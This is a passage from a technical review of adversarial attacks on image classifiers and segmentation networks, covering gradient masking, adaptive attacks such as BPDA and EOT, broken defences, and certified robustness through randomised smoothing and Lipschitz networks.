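|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet (VGG) | 43.0 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| FCN8s (VGG) | 68.7 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| FCN8s (ResNet) | 68.8 | 32.0 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| Deeplab v2, one scale (ResNet) | 73.3 | 27.7 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| Deeplab v2, multi-scale (ResNet) | 73.9 | 39.2 | 20.9 | 15.5 |
| PSPNet (ResNet) | 75.9 | 29.2 | 7.8 | 11.1 |

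Without an attack, PSPNet was the most accurate network, but multi-scale Deeplab v2 kept a higher IoU in all three attack columns. Networks with ResNet backbones generally did better than those with VGG backbones. Network size mattered less than Mądry and colleagues' work on classifiers had suggested. On Cityscapes, the 1.5-megabyte E-Net was about as robust as a network more than 300 times larger.

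Multi-scale Deeplab v2 processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel. Perturbations lose much of their effect when the image is resized. An iterated attack computed at half size did not lower the full-size network's IoU, whereas one computed at full size reduced it to 15.5% of its clean value. However, when a white-box attacker computed the gradient through all three scales at once, the iterated attack left the multi-scale network with 21.5% of its clean IoU, only six percentage points more than the full-size network.

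Arnab and colleagues found the same pattern when they altered the image before passing it to the network. Random JPEG compression raised Deeplab v2's IoU under the iterated attack from 15.5% to 47.7%, but the IoU fell to 19.7% once the attack averaged its gradients over random compressions.

Their other main result concerned conditional random fields (CRFs), which revise a predicted map so that pixels that are close together or similar in colour tend to get the same label. CRF-RNN, which consists of FCN8s followed by a CRF, withstood untargeted attacks better than FCN8s alone. Stronger smoothing did not make it more robust, although smoothing might be expected to remove the effects of adversarial perturbations, which look like fine-grained noise. The apparent robustness was instead associated with the network's confidence, which averaged 99.1% with the CRF and 95.2% without it.

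This was gradient masking, as in defensive distillation, and Arnab and colleagues got around it in two ways. First, they computed single-step perturbations on FCN8s alone, which damaged CRF-RNN more than perturbations computed on CRF-RNN itself. Second, they targeted the least likely class, whose probability is near 0 and whose gradient is therefore large. These attacks affected the two networks almost equally.

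For safety-critical applications, Arnab and colleagues recommended networks like Deeplab v2, which combine a ResNet backbone with multi-scale processing. They also advised engineers to test candidates against several attacks before deployment. Their evidence for Deeplab v2 came from PASCAL VOC, a collection of internet photographs. They did not test it on Cityscapes street scenes, where PSPNet was usually the most robust.

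### Why segmentation networks looked sturdier

Metzen and colleagues had written that overlapping receptive fields make the space of perturbations for segmentation "presumably smaller" than for classification. They offered this as a reason to find their universal patterns surprising, not as a measurement. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), repeated the argument. Multi-scale Deeplab v2 still had an IoU of 20.9% after ten attack steps at 8/255, while the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Mądry and colleagues' tests had an accuracy of 3.5% under PGD with the same budget. These scores are weak evidence about which kind of network is easier to attack, because a partly correct map raises IoU but accuracy counts only fully correct answers.

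The attacks that produced the higher scores were also weak. Arnab and colleagues took the number of steps from earlier work on classifiers, which gave 10 steps of 1/255 for a budget of 8/255. A colour value could reach the edge of that budget only if nearly every step moved it in the same direction. Arnab and colleagues also used ordinary cross-entropy, although DAG and the universal attack had already shown ways to stop optimising pixels that had already flipped.

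On Cityscapes, Arnab and colleagues found that single-step attacks did more damage than iterated ones at large budgets. They suggested that something about the dataset might be responsible, but more likely the iterated attack was poorly tuned. DAG, with more steps and a better objective, had already brought a comparable FCN down to about 4% mIoU in 2017.

In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) later stressed that evaluations need many iterations and several different attacks. They also noted that most early attacks had been tested only on normally trained networks, so it was unclear how robust defended networks would be.

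### The first adversarial training for segmentation

Xu, Zhao and Jia described their *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2020, final version 2021) as the first comprehensive study of adversarial training for semantic segmentation. Metzen and colleagues mention a narrower precedent, a 2016 project that trained on adversarial examples to reduce overfitting in mammogram segmentation, and the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) lists another, a training method against universal patterns.

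Xu and colleagues began with standard adversarial training (SAT). Half of each batch was clean images, and the other half was images perturbed against the network's current weights. They included clean images to help preserve accuracy on them, whereas Mądry and colleagues had trained on perturbed images only. They computed the perturbations with three steps of the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start, using a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255) on the 0–1 colour scale.

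Their main method, DDC-AT, kept the mixed batches but treated the pixels of clean images differently. During training the network has a main branch and an auxiliary branch, which share a backbone and each predict labels. For every clean image, the trainer computes a perturbed copy and compares the two predicted maps:

- If a pixel keeps its label under attack, the main branch learns from the clean pixel.
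- If the label changes, the pixel probably lies near a decision boundary, and the auxiliary branch learns from it.
- The main branch learns from all pixels of perturbed images.

A third branch, the mask branch, learns to predict which clean pixels will change label, and its predictions determine which branch handles each pixel. This split is meant to keep the main branch from having to fit a sensitive clean pixel and its very different perturbed version at the same time. As training continues, the sensitive pixels become more stable and move to the main branch, until almost none are left in the auxiliary branch. The engineer then discards the auxiliary and mask branches, so the finished network needs no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

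With a PSPNet, Xu and colleagues reported the following mIoU, in per cent, under white-box BIM at the training budget:

| Dataset and training | No attack | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ordinary | 76.9 | 18.9 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| VOC, SAT | 74.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 | 27.9 |
| VOC, DDC-AT | 76.0 | 75.6 | 47.9 | 33.8 |
| Cityscapes, ordinary | 74.6 | 26.2 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Cityscapes, SAT | 69.0 | 46.7 | 32.9 | 25.8 |
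| Cityscapes, DDC-AT | 71.7 | 50.2 | 34.7 | 28.7 |

DDC-AT lost less than one point of clean mIoU on VOC and about three on Cityscapes. Its advantage over SAT at six steps was clearer on Cityscapes than on VOC. Results on Cityscapes varied by a point or less between training runs, while the standard deviations on VOC were 3.2 and 4.0 points.

On VOC, two steps of BIM barely reduced the DDC-AT network's mIoU, but six steps cut it by more than half. Xu and colleagues argued that the decline stopped there, because using 10 or 20 steps instead of six changed the mean mIoU by no more than 2.5%. They took the results at high step counts as a lower bound on performance under attack. But the plateau shows only that this attack stopped improving, and they had trained the network against the same kind of attack, with the same loss, budget and step size.

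The transfer tests gave another reason for caution. Two-step perturbations computed on another adversarially trained network reduced the DDC-AT network's mIoU on VOC to 61.5%, while two steps with full access to its own weights left it at 75.6%. This suggested gradient masking, but the evidence was inconclusive because the attack using the network's own weights lowered mIoU more at four and six steps.

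Xu and colleagues also reported higher scores for DDC-AT than for SAT under the Carlini–Wagner attack, an ℓ2 version of BIM, and DeepFool, which searches for a small perturbation that crosses a decision boundary. They reported in 2021 that a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT reached 71.7% mIoU on clean street scenes and 28.7% under six steps of BIM, compared with 2.1% for an undefended network under the same attack. Halmosi and Jelasity later used stronger attacks to show that the DDC-AT networks were not robust.

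## 2018 to 2020: hidden gradients and attacks fitted to the defence

Defensive distillation and the segmentation network CRF-RNN both looked robust because their gradients were close to zero, but attackers defeated both by finding adversarial perturbations another way. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had defined this effect, gradient masking, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). A defence masks gradients if some perturbation within the budget still changes the model's label, but the gradient of the loss does not help an attacker find it. The gradient may be zero, undefined or random, or it may point in a useless direction. In a robust model, the decision boundary is far enough from the image that no perturbation within the budget changes the label.

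A network can learn to mask its gradients during training, as Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network did. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design, intentionally or not, makes masking unavoidable. They called the effect obfuscated gradients and found three forms of it. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, stochastic gradients vary randomly between runs, and vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large over a long computation. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients.

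### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Buckman and colleagues designed thermometer encoding to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.68 becomes 1111110000 and 0.71 becomes 1111111000. The row stays the same between 0.61 and 0.69, then jumps just above 0.7. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it gives PGD no direction in which to change the image.

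Athalye and colleagues got around this with backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A computer normally finds a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through every layer to the loss, and the backward pass returns from the loss to the image, multiplying the layers' slopes along the way. BPDA changes only the backward pass:

1. Run the image forward through the real defence and compute the loss.
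2. Work backwards, but at the layer without a usable slope, substitute the slope of a smooth function that resembles it.
3. Take an attack step along the resulting gradient, and repeat.

The smooth substitute for entry k of the thermometer code is the ramp min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1). At x = 0.68, the first six ramps have a slope of 1 and the other four a slope of 0, so the attacker again learns which way to move the colour value.

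Many other defences pass the image through a preprocessor g that changes it only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x. The substitute is then the identity function, whose slope is 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the preprocessed image and uses it to modify the original. This was enough to defeat JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which rounds colour values to fewer levels.

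BPDA gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than one with exact gradients. The forward pass still has to use the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective.

Buckman and colleagues reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for thermometer encoding at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 0%. They reported 80% when they added adversarial training, but BPDA reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding made the network less robust, probably because Buckman and colleagues generated the training examples with their own weaker attack.

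### Random defences and EOT

Xie and colleagues proposed a defence for ImageNet classifiers that rescales each image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. This gives 12,528 possible arrangements, and a gradient computed for one may not work for another. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set of arrangements and reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. They called an attack on many more arrangements "computationally impossible".

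Expectation over transformation (EOT) avoids the problem by sampling. For a random transformation t, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from n random draws:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ_i ∇ₓ L(f(t_i(x)), y)

At each step, the attacker draws n new transformations, computes the gradient through each one back to the original image, and updates the image once using the average. The new draws keep the perturbation from fitting only a few arrangements, which was the flaw in Xie and colleagues' test. EOT reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

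Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues, randomly switches off neurons. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues fixed a division by near-zero numbers that made the gradients explode, then averaged ten gradients per step, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at the same budget. Some of the image transformations proposed by Guo and colleagues were random and non-differentiable, so the attack on these combined EOT with BPDA.

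### Vanishing and exploding gradients

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN clean an image through a long series of network evaluations before classifying it. The gradient through the series is a product of many slopes. If each of 100 stages multiplied the gradient by 0.8, only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it would remain, and if each multiplied it by 1.2, it would grow about 80-million-fold. BPDA with the identity function skips the whole series when computing the gradient, and it reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9%.

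Defense-GAN replaces the input with the closest image that a generator network G can produce from a short code z. Athalye and colleagues tried a different remedy here, called reparameterisation, in which the attacker searches over the codes instead of the pixels:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c·ℓ(G(z))

The search looks for outputs of the generator G with a low loss ℓ, which means that the classifier labels them wrongly. A perfect cleaning step would leave these images unchanged because they are already outputs of G, so the gradient has to pass through G only once. The search succeeded on every digit, with perturbations on average 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network. However, the real Defense-GAN finds the closest output of G only approximately, and this error changed the adversarial digits enough that they no longer fooled the classifier. Athalye and colleagues then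 used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of the images.

### What was left of the ICLR 2018 defences

| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, strongest versions | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
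| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | over 95% | 55% |

Athalye and colleagues counted six of the seven as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. The seven were those in the table, activation pruning, and a detector based on how far an image lies from its neighbours inside the network, which its designers had not proposed as a defence. The detector classified 97% of high-confidence adversarial images as harmless, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

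The two defences that kept their claimed accuracy both used adversarial training. One was Mądry and colleagues' method, which kept over 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. The other was a variant with a claimed accuracy of only 16% at the same budget. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) still listed adversarial training and its variants as the only uncertified defences that nobody had circumvented. Athalye and colleagues noted, however, that adversarial training was hard to run at ImageNet scale and that training on ℓ∞ perturbations gave little protection under other norms. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) repeats both criticisms and adds that adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

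### Warning signs

Several of the defences had shown signs of masking in their own published results. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs:

- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. The iterative attack has more chances to raise the loss, so a worse result suggests that it got stuck. Arnab and colleagues had seen this on Cityscapes.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. Buckman and colleagues' strongest network had 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% under perturbations transferred from another network.
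- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change every colour value completely.
- A larger budget does not lower accuracy, although it includes every perturbation that the smaller one allowed.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points inside the budget, finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) gives a clear example of a failed budget test. A CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples at 16/255 was more accurate under FGSM at 16/255 (88.5%) than at 8/255 (77%). But it failed completely under PGD, like the FGSM-trained network that Mądry and colleagues tested.

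Gomes also plotted the loss along the gradient direction, which revealed a sixth sign, a spiky loss surface. The loss rises quickly and stays high in an undefended network, and rises slowly in a robust one. In the masked networks it rose sharply very close to the image and then fell, so an attack that followed the gradient to the edge of the budget went past the narrow peak.

These signs still appear in recent work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on ballots, ran an iterative attack with a budget of 255/255 and found that one network kept 16% accuracy. It attributed this to the cross-entropy loss, as Carlini and Wagner had for distilled networks. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a defence that compresses images before classification resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed under black-box attacks and BPDA.

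A network can also pass most of these tests and still have no robustness. One of Gomes's networks, trained with a limit on the size of its weight updates, had lower accuracy under PGD (11.5%) than under a black-box attack (41%), as expected. Its accuracy also fell as the perturbation budget grew, and reached zero when the budget was unlimited. But a stronger set of attacks reduced its accuracy to 0% at 8/255. The only sign of a problem was its 54% accuracy under FGSM, far higher than under PGD.

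### CLEVER, a score that masking also fools

CLEVER, a score proposed by Weng and colleagues in 2018, estimates a network's robustness without attacking it. It approximates the local Lipschitz constant, the most that a function can change per unit of change in its input. If the correct class leads by 2 logits and the lead can shrink by at most 10 per unit of distance, no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can change the label. CLEVER computes the gradient at randomly sampled points near the image and infers the largest slope statistically. The score is therefore an estimated lower bound on the perturbation an attacker needs, whereas an attack gives only an upper bound.

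Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a simple counterexample. Take any vulnerable network and round its inputs first with a staircase function:

h(x) = ceil(c·x)/c

With c = 255, the rounding removes only precision beyond 8 bits, and the network remains as vulnerable as before. But the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

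Weng and colleagues could have replied that they intended CLEVER only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The function then meets CLEVER's condition, and as the ramps get narrower, the chance that any sample lands on one approaches zero. He also pointed out that a computer rounds every number, so no network running on one strictly meets the condition unless its output is constant. A saturated neuron can produce the same false zero by accident, and the user gets no warning. An estimate of a lower bound can therefore lie above the true value, so a good CLEVER score does not prove that a network is safe.

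### The 2019 advice on evaluation

In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues published advice based on these failures. Above all, they said evaluators should attack each defence with full knowledge of how it works. Existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because other researchers tuned them against older defences. Results against an attacker who does not know about the defence are also of little use.

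Much of the rest concerns attacks that stop too early. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a white-box attack may need 100 or even 1,000 steps to converge. Arnab and colleagues had used 10 at that budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest starting from at least ten random points and doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate does not rise. Black-box attacks may require over 100,000 queries. Slowness does not justify stopping an attack early, because a defence that only makes attacks take longer is no more robust.

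They also warn against testing a network only with the attack used to train it, as Xu and colleagues did for their main DDC-AT results. To expose masking, the evaluator should add at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that sees only the final label. For a random defence, the evaluator can first fix the randomness to a single value. If the attack still fails, the attack is probably faulty. The evaluator can also remove the defence and confirm that the attack then works. A new attack should first succeed against a defence already known to be broken.

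Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to publish their code and trained models. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them. At the time, only about one paper re-evaluated older defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

### Thirteen more defences

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen recent defences from the main machine-learning conferences and broke all of them, without inventing any new technique. The designers of twelve confirmed the results. Five of the CIFAR-10 results, for ℓ∞ budgets, were:

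| Defence | Budget | Original attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| One detector per class | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

The k-winners-take-all defence masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image alters which neurons are active and makes the loss jump. Even for perturbations of at most 0.1% of the colour range, the loss had flat stretches and sudden steps. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps. The attack used two million gradients per image, and the network had almost no robustness to it.

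### One defence in full: error-correcting codes

Verma and Swami borrowed their defence from telecommunications, where extra bits let a receiver correct errors. They gave each class a binary code word and trained a separate network to predict each bit. For example, "stop" might have the code 11100 and "speed limit" the code 00111. If an attack on a stop sign flips the first bit, the networks return 01100, which differs from "stop" in one place and from "speed limit" in three, so the answer is still "stop". The defence works if a perturbation that fools one network usually fails to fool the others.

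Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. An attack with that budget can turn every image entirely grey, which should leave an accuracy of about 10% with ten equally common classes. Verma and Swami had taken the same accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy dropped quickly as the budget grew.

The cause was in the code, which passed each network's output through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The code then took a logarithm, applied a softmax and took another logarithm for the cross-entropy loss. This sequence is numerically fragile. For example, the sigmoid turns a raw output of 20 into 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope is 0.

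Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm from the version they attacked, and replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the scores directly. PGD then reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%. To find the remaining adversarial images, they targeted each of the nine wrong labels from five random starting points and kept any successful image from any step, even if a later step undid it. With these 45 runs per image, each of 100 steps, accuracy fell below 5%.

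### What makes an attack adaptive

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using everything known about the defence and limited only by the threat model. Changing the defence therefore requires a new attack. Reusing a technique that broke an earlier defence does not meet this definition, and doing so caused many of the failures in 2020.

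ME-Net randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image. Its designers had already tested it with BPDA, but they computed each step's gradient from a single random deletion. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients from 40 deletions, the accuracy of the adversarially trained version under attack fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieved by itself.

The defence with one detector per class had a subtler problem, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. Its designers had attacked it using a new loss, the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. Even a perfect optimiser could maximise this loss without causing an error, because raising all the detectors' scores equally increases the loss but leaves the predicted label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and raised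 its score relative to the others, which cut accuracy from 55% to 37%.

A checklist cannot guarantee that an attack fits the defence, because its authors write it before seeing the defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, rounding the input stops ordinary gradient attacks and randomness stops most query-based ones, but neither removes the adversarial perturbations. A strong defence can also miss items on a checklist. Carlini and colleagues note that Mądry and colleagues' defence, one of the strongest known, did not meet every item on the Carlini checklist.

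The evaluator therefore has to judge when to stop. For the detector defence, Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 37% because the design gave no reason to expect masking, and because doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts gained only one more percentage point. They accepted that this was not a proof, and they doubted that software could replace such judgement. AutoAttack, an automated suite published in 2020, had been run on four of the same thirteen defences and only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, still finds no single procedure for detecting gradient masking that covers deterministic defences, random defences, and newer multimodal and agent systems.

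## 2019 to 2026: guarantees against every perturbation of a given size

By 2019, stronger attacks had broken most of the defences that researchers had re-tested. These failures led a growing number of researchers to seek proofs that no adversarial perturbation exists within a stated size limit, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

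The most direct way to prove robustness is to encode the network and all allowed perturbations as a system of constraints and have a solver search for a counterexample. In 2019 no exact method of this kind worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neuron outputs, too few for ImageNet. Faster methods carry a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. These ranges are wider than the true ones, so the methods never certify a vulnerable image but fail to certify many robust ones.

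A model's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and with a certificate. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training certifiable networks, treats certified accuracy as a lower bound on the true robust accuracy and the accuracy measured with attacks as an upper bound. Later attacks can lower the upper bound but not the certified accuracy.

A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that a model which is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified region. Evaluators avoid this problem by counting only test images that the model labels correctly, but a car on the road has no true label to compare with. Cullen, Montague and colleagues add in *Position* (2025) that an attacked image can also receive a certificate. If a model labels a perturbed stop sign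 "speed limit", the certificate may guarantee that further perturbations within the certified size won't change that label.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method works with any classifier f, whatever its architecture. It builds a smoothed classifier g, which adds random noise to the image many times and returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

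Each colour value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A small perturbation δ shifts the distribution of noisy images slightly, so the shifted distribution still overlaps most of the original and the vote cannot change much.

To get an exact limit, suppose that there are two classes and that f gives the correct one on a share p of the noisy images, with p above ½. Nothing else is known about f, so the proof has to allow for the worst classifier consistent with p. Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For a share p of the noise to land on the correct side, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of normal draws fall below 2.33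 standard deviations above the mean. The perturbation brings the image closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖₂, which reduces the correct share to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This stays above ½, and g keeps its label, for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With more than two classes, R is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the shares of the top class and the runner-up. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the simpler formula never overstates R. Two earlier groups had proved smaller radii for the same kind of classifier. Cohen and colleagues' radius is the largest provable from the class shares alone.

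With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58 on the 0–1 colour scale. The certificate then covers a change of up to 148 of 255 steps in a single colour value, but a much smaller change per value if the attacker alters all of them. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and moving each by e gives an ℓ2 norm of √150,528 × e, or about 388e. The certificate therefore covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 0.58/388, which is about 0.38/255. RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255, about ten times as large.

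Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower confidence bound on that class's share. If this bound is above ½, they use it in place of p in the formula; otherwise the procedure abstains. For each image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound on p is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. With 1,000 copies, the radius could not exceed 0.62 for the same σ.

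On 500 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50 trained on noisy photographs, they reported:

| Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image, so accuracy falls even without an attack. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Labelling an image from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure then abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can make it abstain more often by pushing the vote close to a tie, even while staying within the certified radius.

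### Networks with a built-in limit

A second route uses the Lipschitz constant L, the limit on how fast a network's output can change, which the CLEVER score only estimated from samples. A proven upper limit on L gives a certificate. For the ℓ2 norm,

R = (largest logit − second-largest logit) / (√2·L)

For the road sign with logits 4, 2 and 1, the lead is 2. If L were 790,000, the product of Szegedy and colleagues' layer bounds for AlexNet, R would be about 0.000002, too small to be useful. If L were 1, R would be 1.41. Engineers therefore build networks from layers that cannot enlarge any change in their input, and train them to still produce large leads. Computing the certificate takes one ordinary run of the network and no sampling, so there is no sampling error.

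The restriction reduces accuracy, especially on large datasets. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales such networks to a billion parameters and reports certified accuracy on ImageNet 8% above earlier Lipschitz work at an ℓ2 radius of 1 and 3% above it at 36/255. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, a perturbation of 36/255 changes each colour value by less than a tenth of one step on the 0–255 scale.

### Certifying every pixel

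Smoothing a segmentation network requires a separate vote for each pixel. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) found two obstacles to doing this directly. The first is that a single unstable pixel, such as one on the edge between a car and the road, can prevent certification of the whole image. The second is multiple testing. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so a 0.1% chance of error at each one would allow about 2,100 false certificates per image.

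Their method, SegCertify, removes the first obstacle by letting the network abstain on individual pixels:

1. Label 10 noisy copies of the image and note each pixel's most frequent class.
2. Label n fresh copies and count how often each pixel receives that class.
3. Test for each pixel whether the true share exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.75.
4. Correct for the number of tests, and abstain on every pixel that fails.

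All remaining pixels share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75. For step 4, Fischer and colleagues use the Holm correction. They rank the N pixels by strength of evidence and test the strongest at an error probability of α/N, the next at α/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. This keeps the chance of at least one false certificate in the image to at most α, which they set to 0.1%.

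The first pixel must therefore pass at an error level of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If its true share were only 0.75, the chance of 100 matching labels in 100 copies would be 0.75¹⁰⁰, or 3 × 10⁻¹³, which is below that level. At τ = 0.95 the same chance is 0.6%, so 100 copies could not certify any pixel. Fischer and colleagues used 500 copies for that threshold.

On 100 Cityscapes images, SegCertify certified the correct label for 88% of pixels at a radius of 0.17 and abstained on 11%. An ordinary network labelled 97% correctly, without any guarantee. On Pascal Context, which has 59 classes of objects and surroundings, SegCertify certified the correct label for 55% of pixels, while the ordinary network labelled 77% correctly. Certifying each Cityscapes image took 93 seconds, compared with half a second for one run of the ordinary network.

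SegCertify's mIoU on Cityscapes was 0.59. Unlike the 88%, this is not a guaranteed minimum, because an attacker may give any label to the pixels where SegCertify abstains. Wrong labels add false positives, which lower the IoU of the classes those pixels are assigned to.

In December 2025, Massena and colleagues published a Lipschitz method that removes the sampling. They rebuilt DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network, from layers that limit its overall Lipschitz constant. Each pixel has its own radius, computed from its logits as for a classifier, but the attacker has to share one budget ε among all the pixels. To flip a group of pixels, ε² must be at least the sum of their squared radii. Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09 and ε is 0.1. The attacker might flip any one of them alone. The squares of the two smallest radii add up to 0.0085, which is below ε²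 = 0.01, but a third brings the sum to 0.0149, so at most two pixels can flip together. Sorting all the pixels by radius gives the worst case for the whole image.

Massena and colleagues compared the method with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, counting abstentions as errors:

| ℓ2 budget | Method | Runs of the network | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
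| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

The Lipschitz method is about 600 times faster, but SegCertify certifies more pixels when it has enough samples, leading by 7.5 points at the larger budget. Part of that lead may come from SegCertify's unconstrained network. When Massena and colleagues ran both methods on the same Lipschitz network, using small photographs of pets, SegCertify needed over 1,000 samples to overtake the Lipschitz method. Their method does not work on networks built on standard attention layers, because those layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and many recent segmentation networks use attention.

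Their polyp results show how weak a valid guarantee can be. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, they could certify only that the network misses no more than 61% of polyp pixels on average, and at 0.3 no more than 87%. The real worst case may be much better, since the proof allows changes to the logits that no change to the image could cause. In attacks on the pet photographs, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widened as the budget grew.

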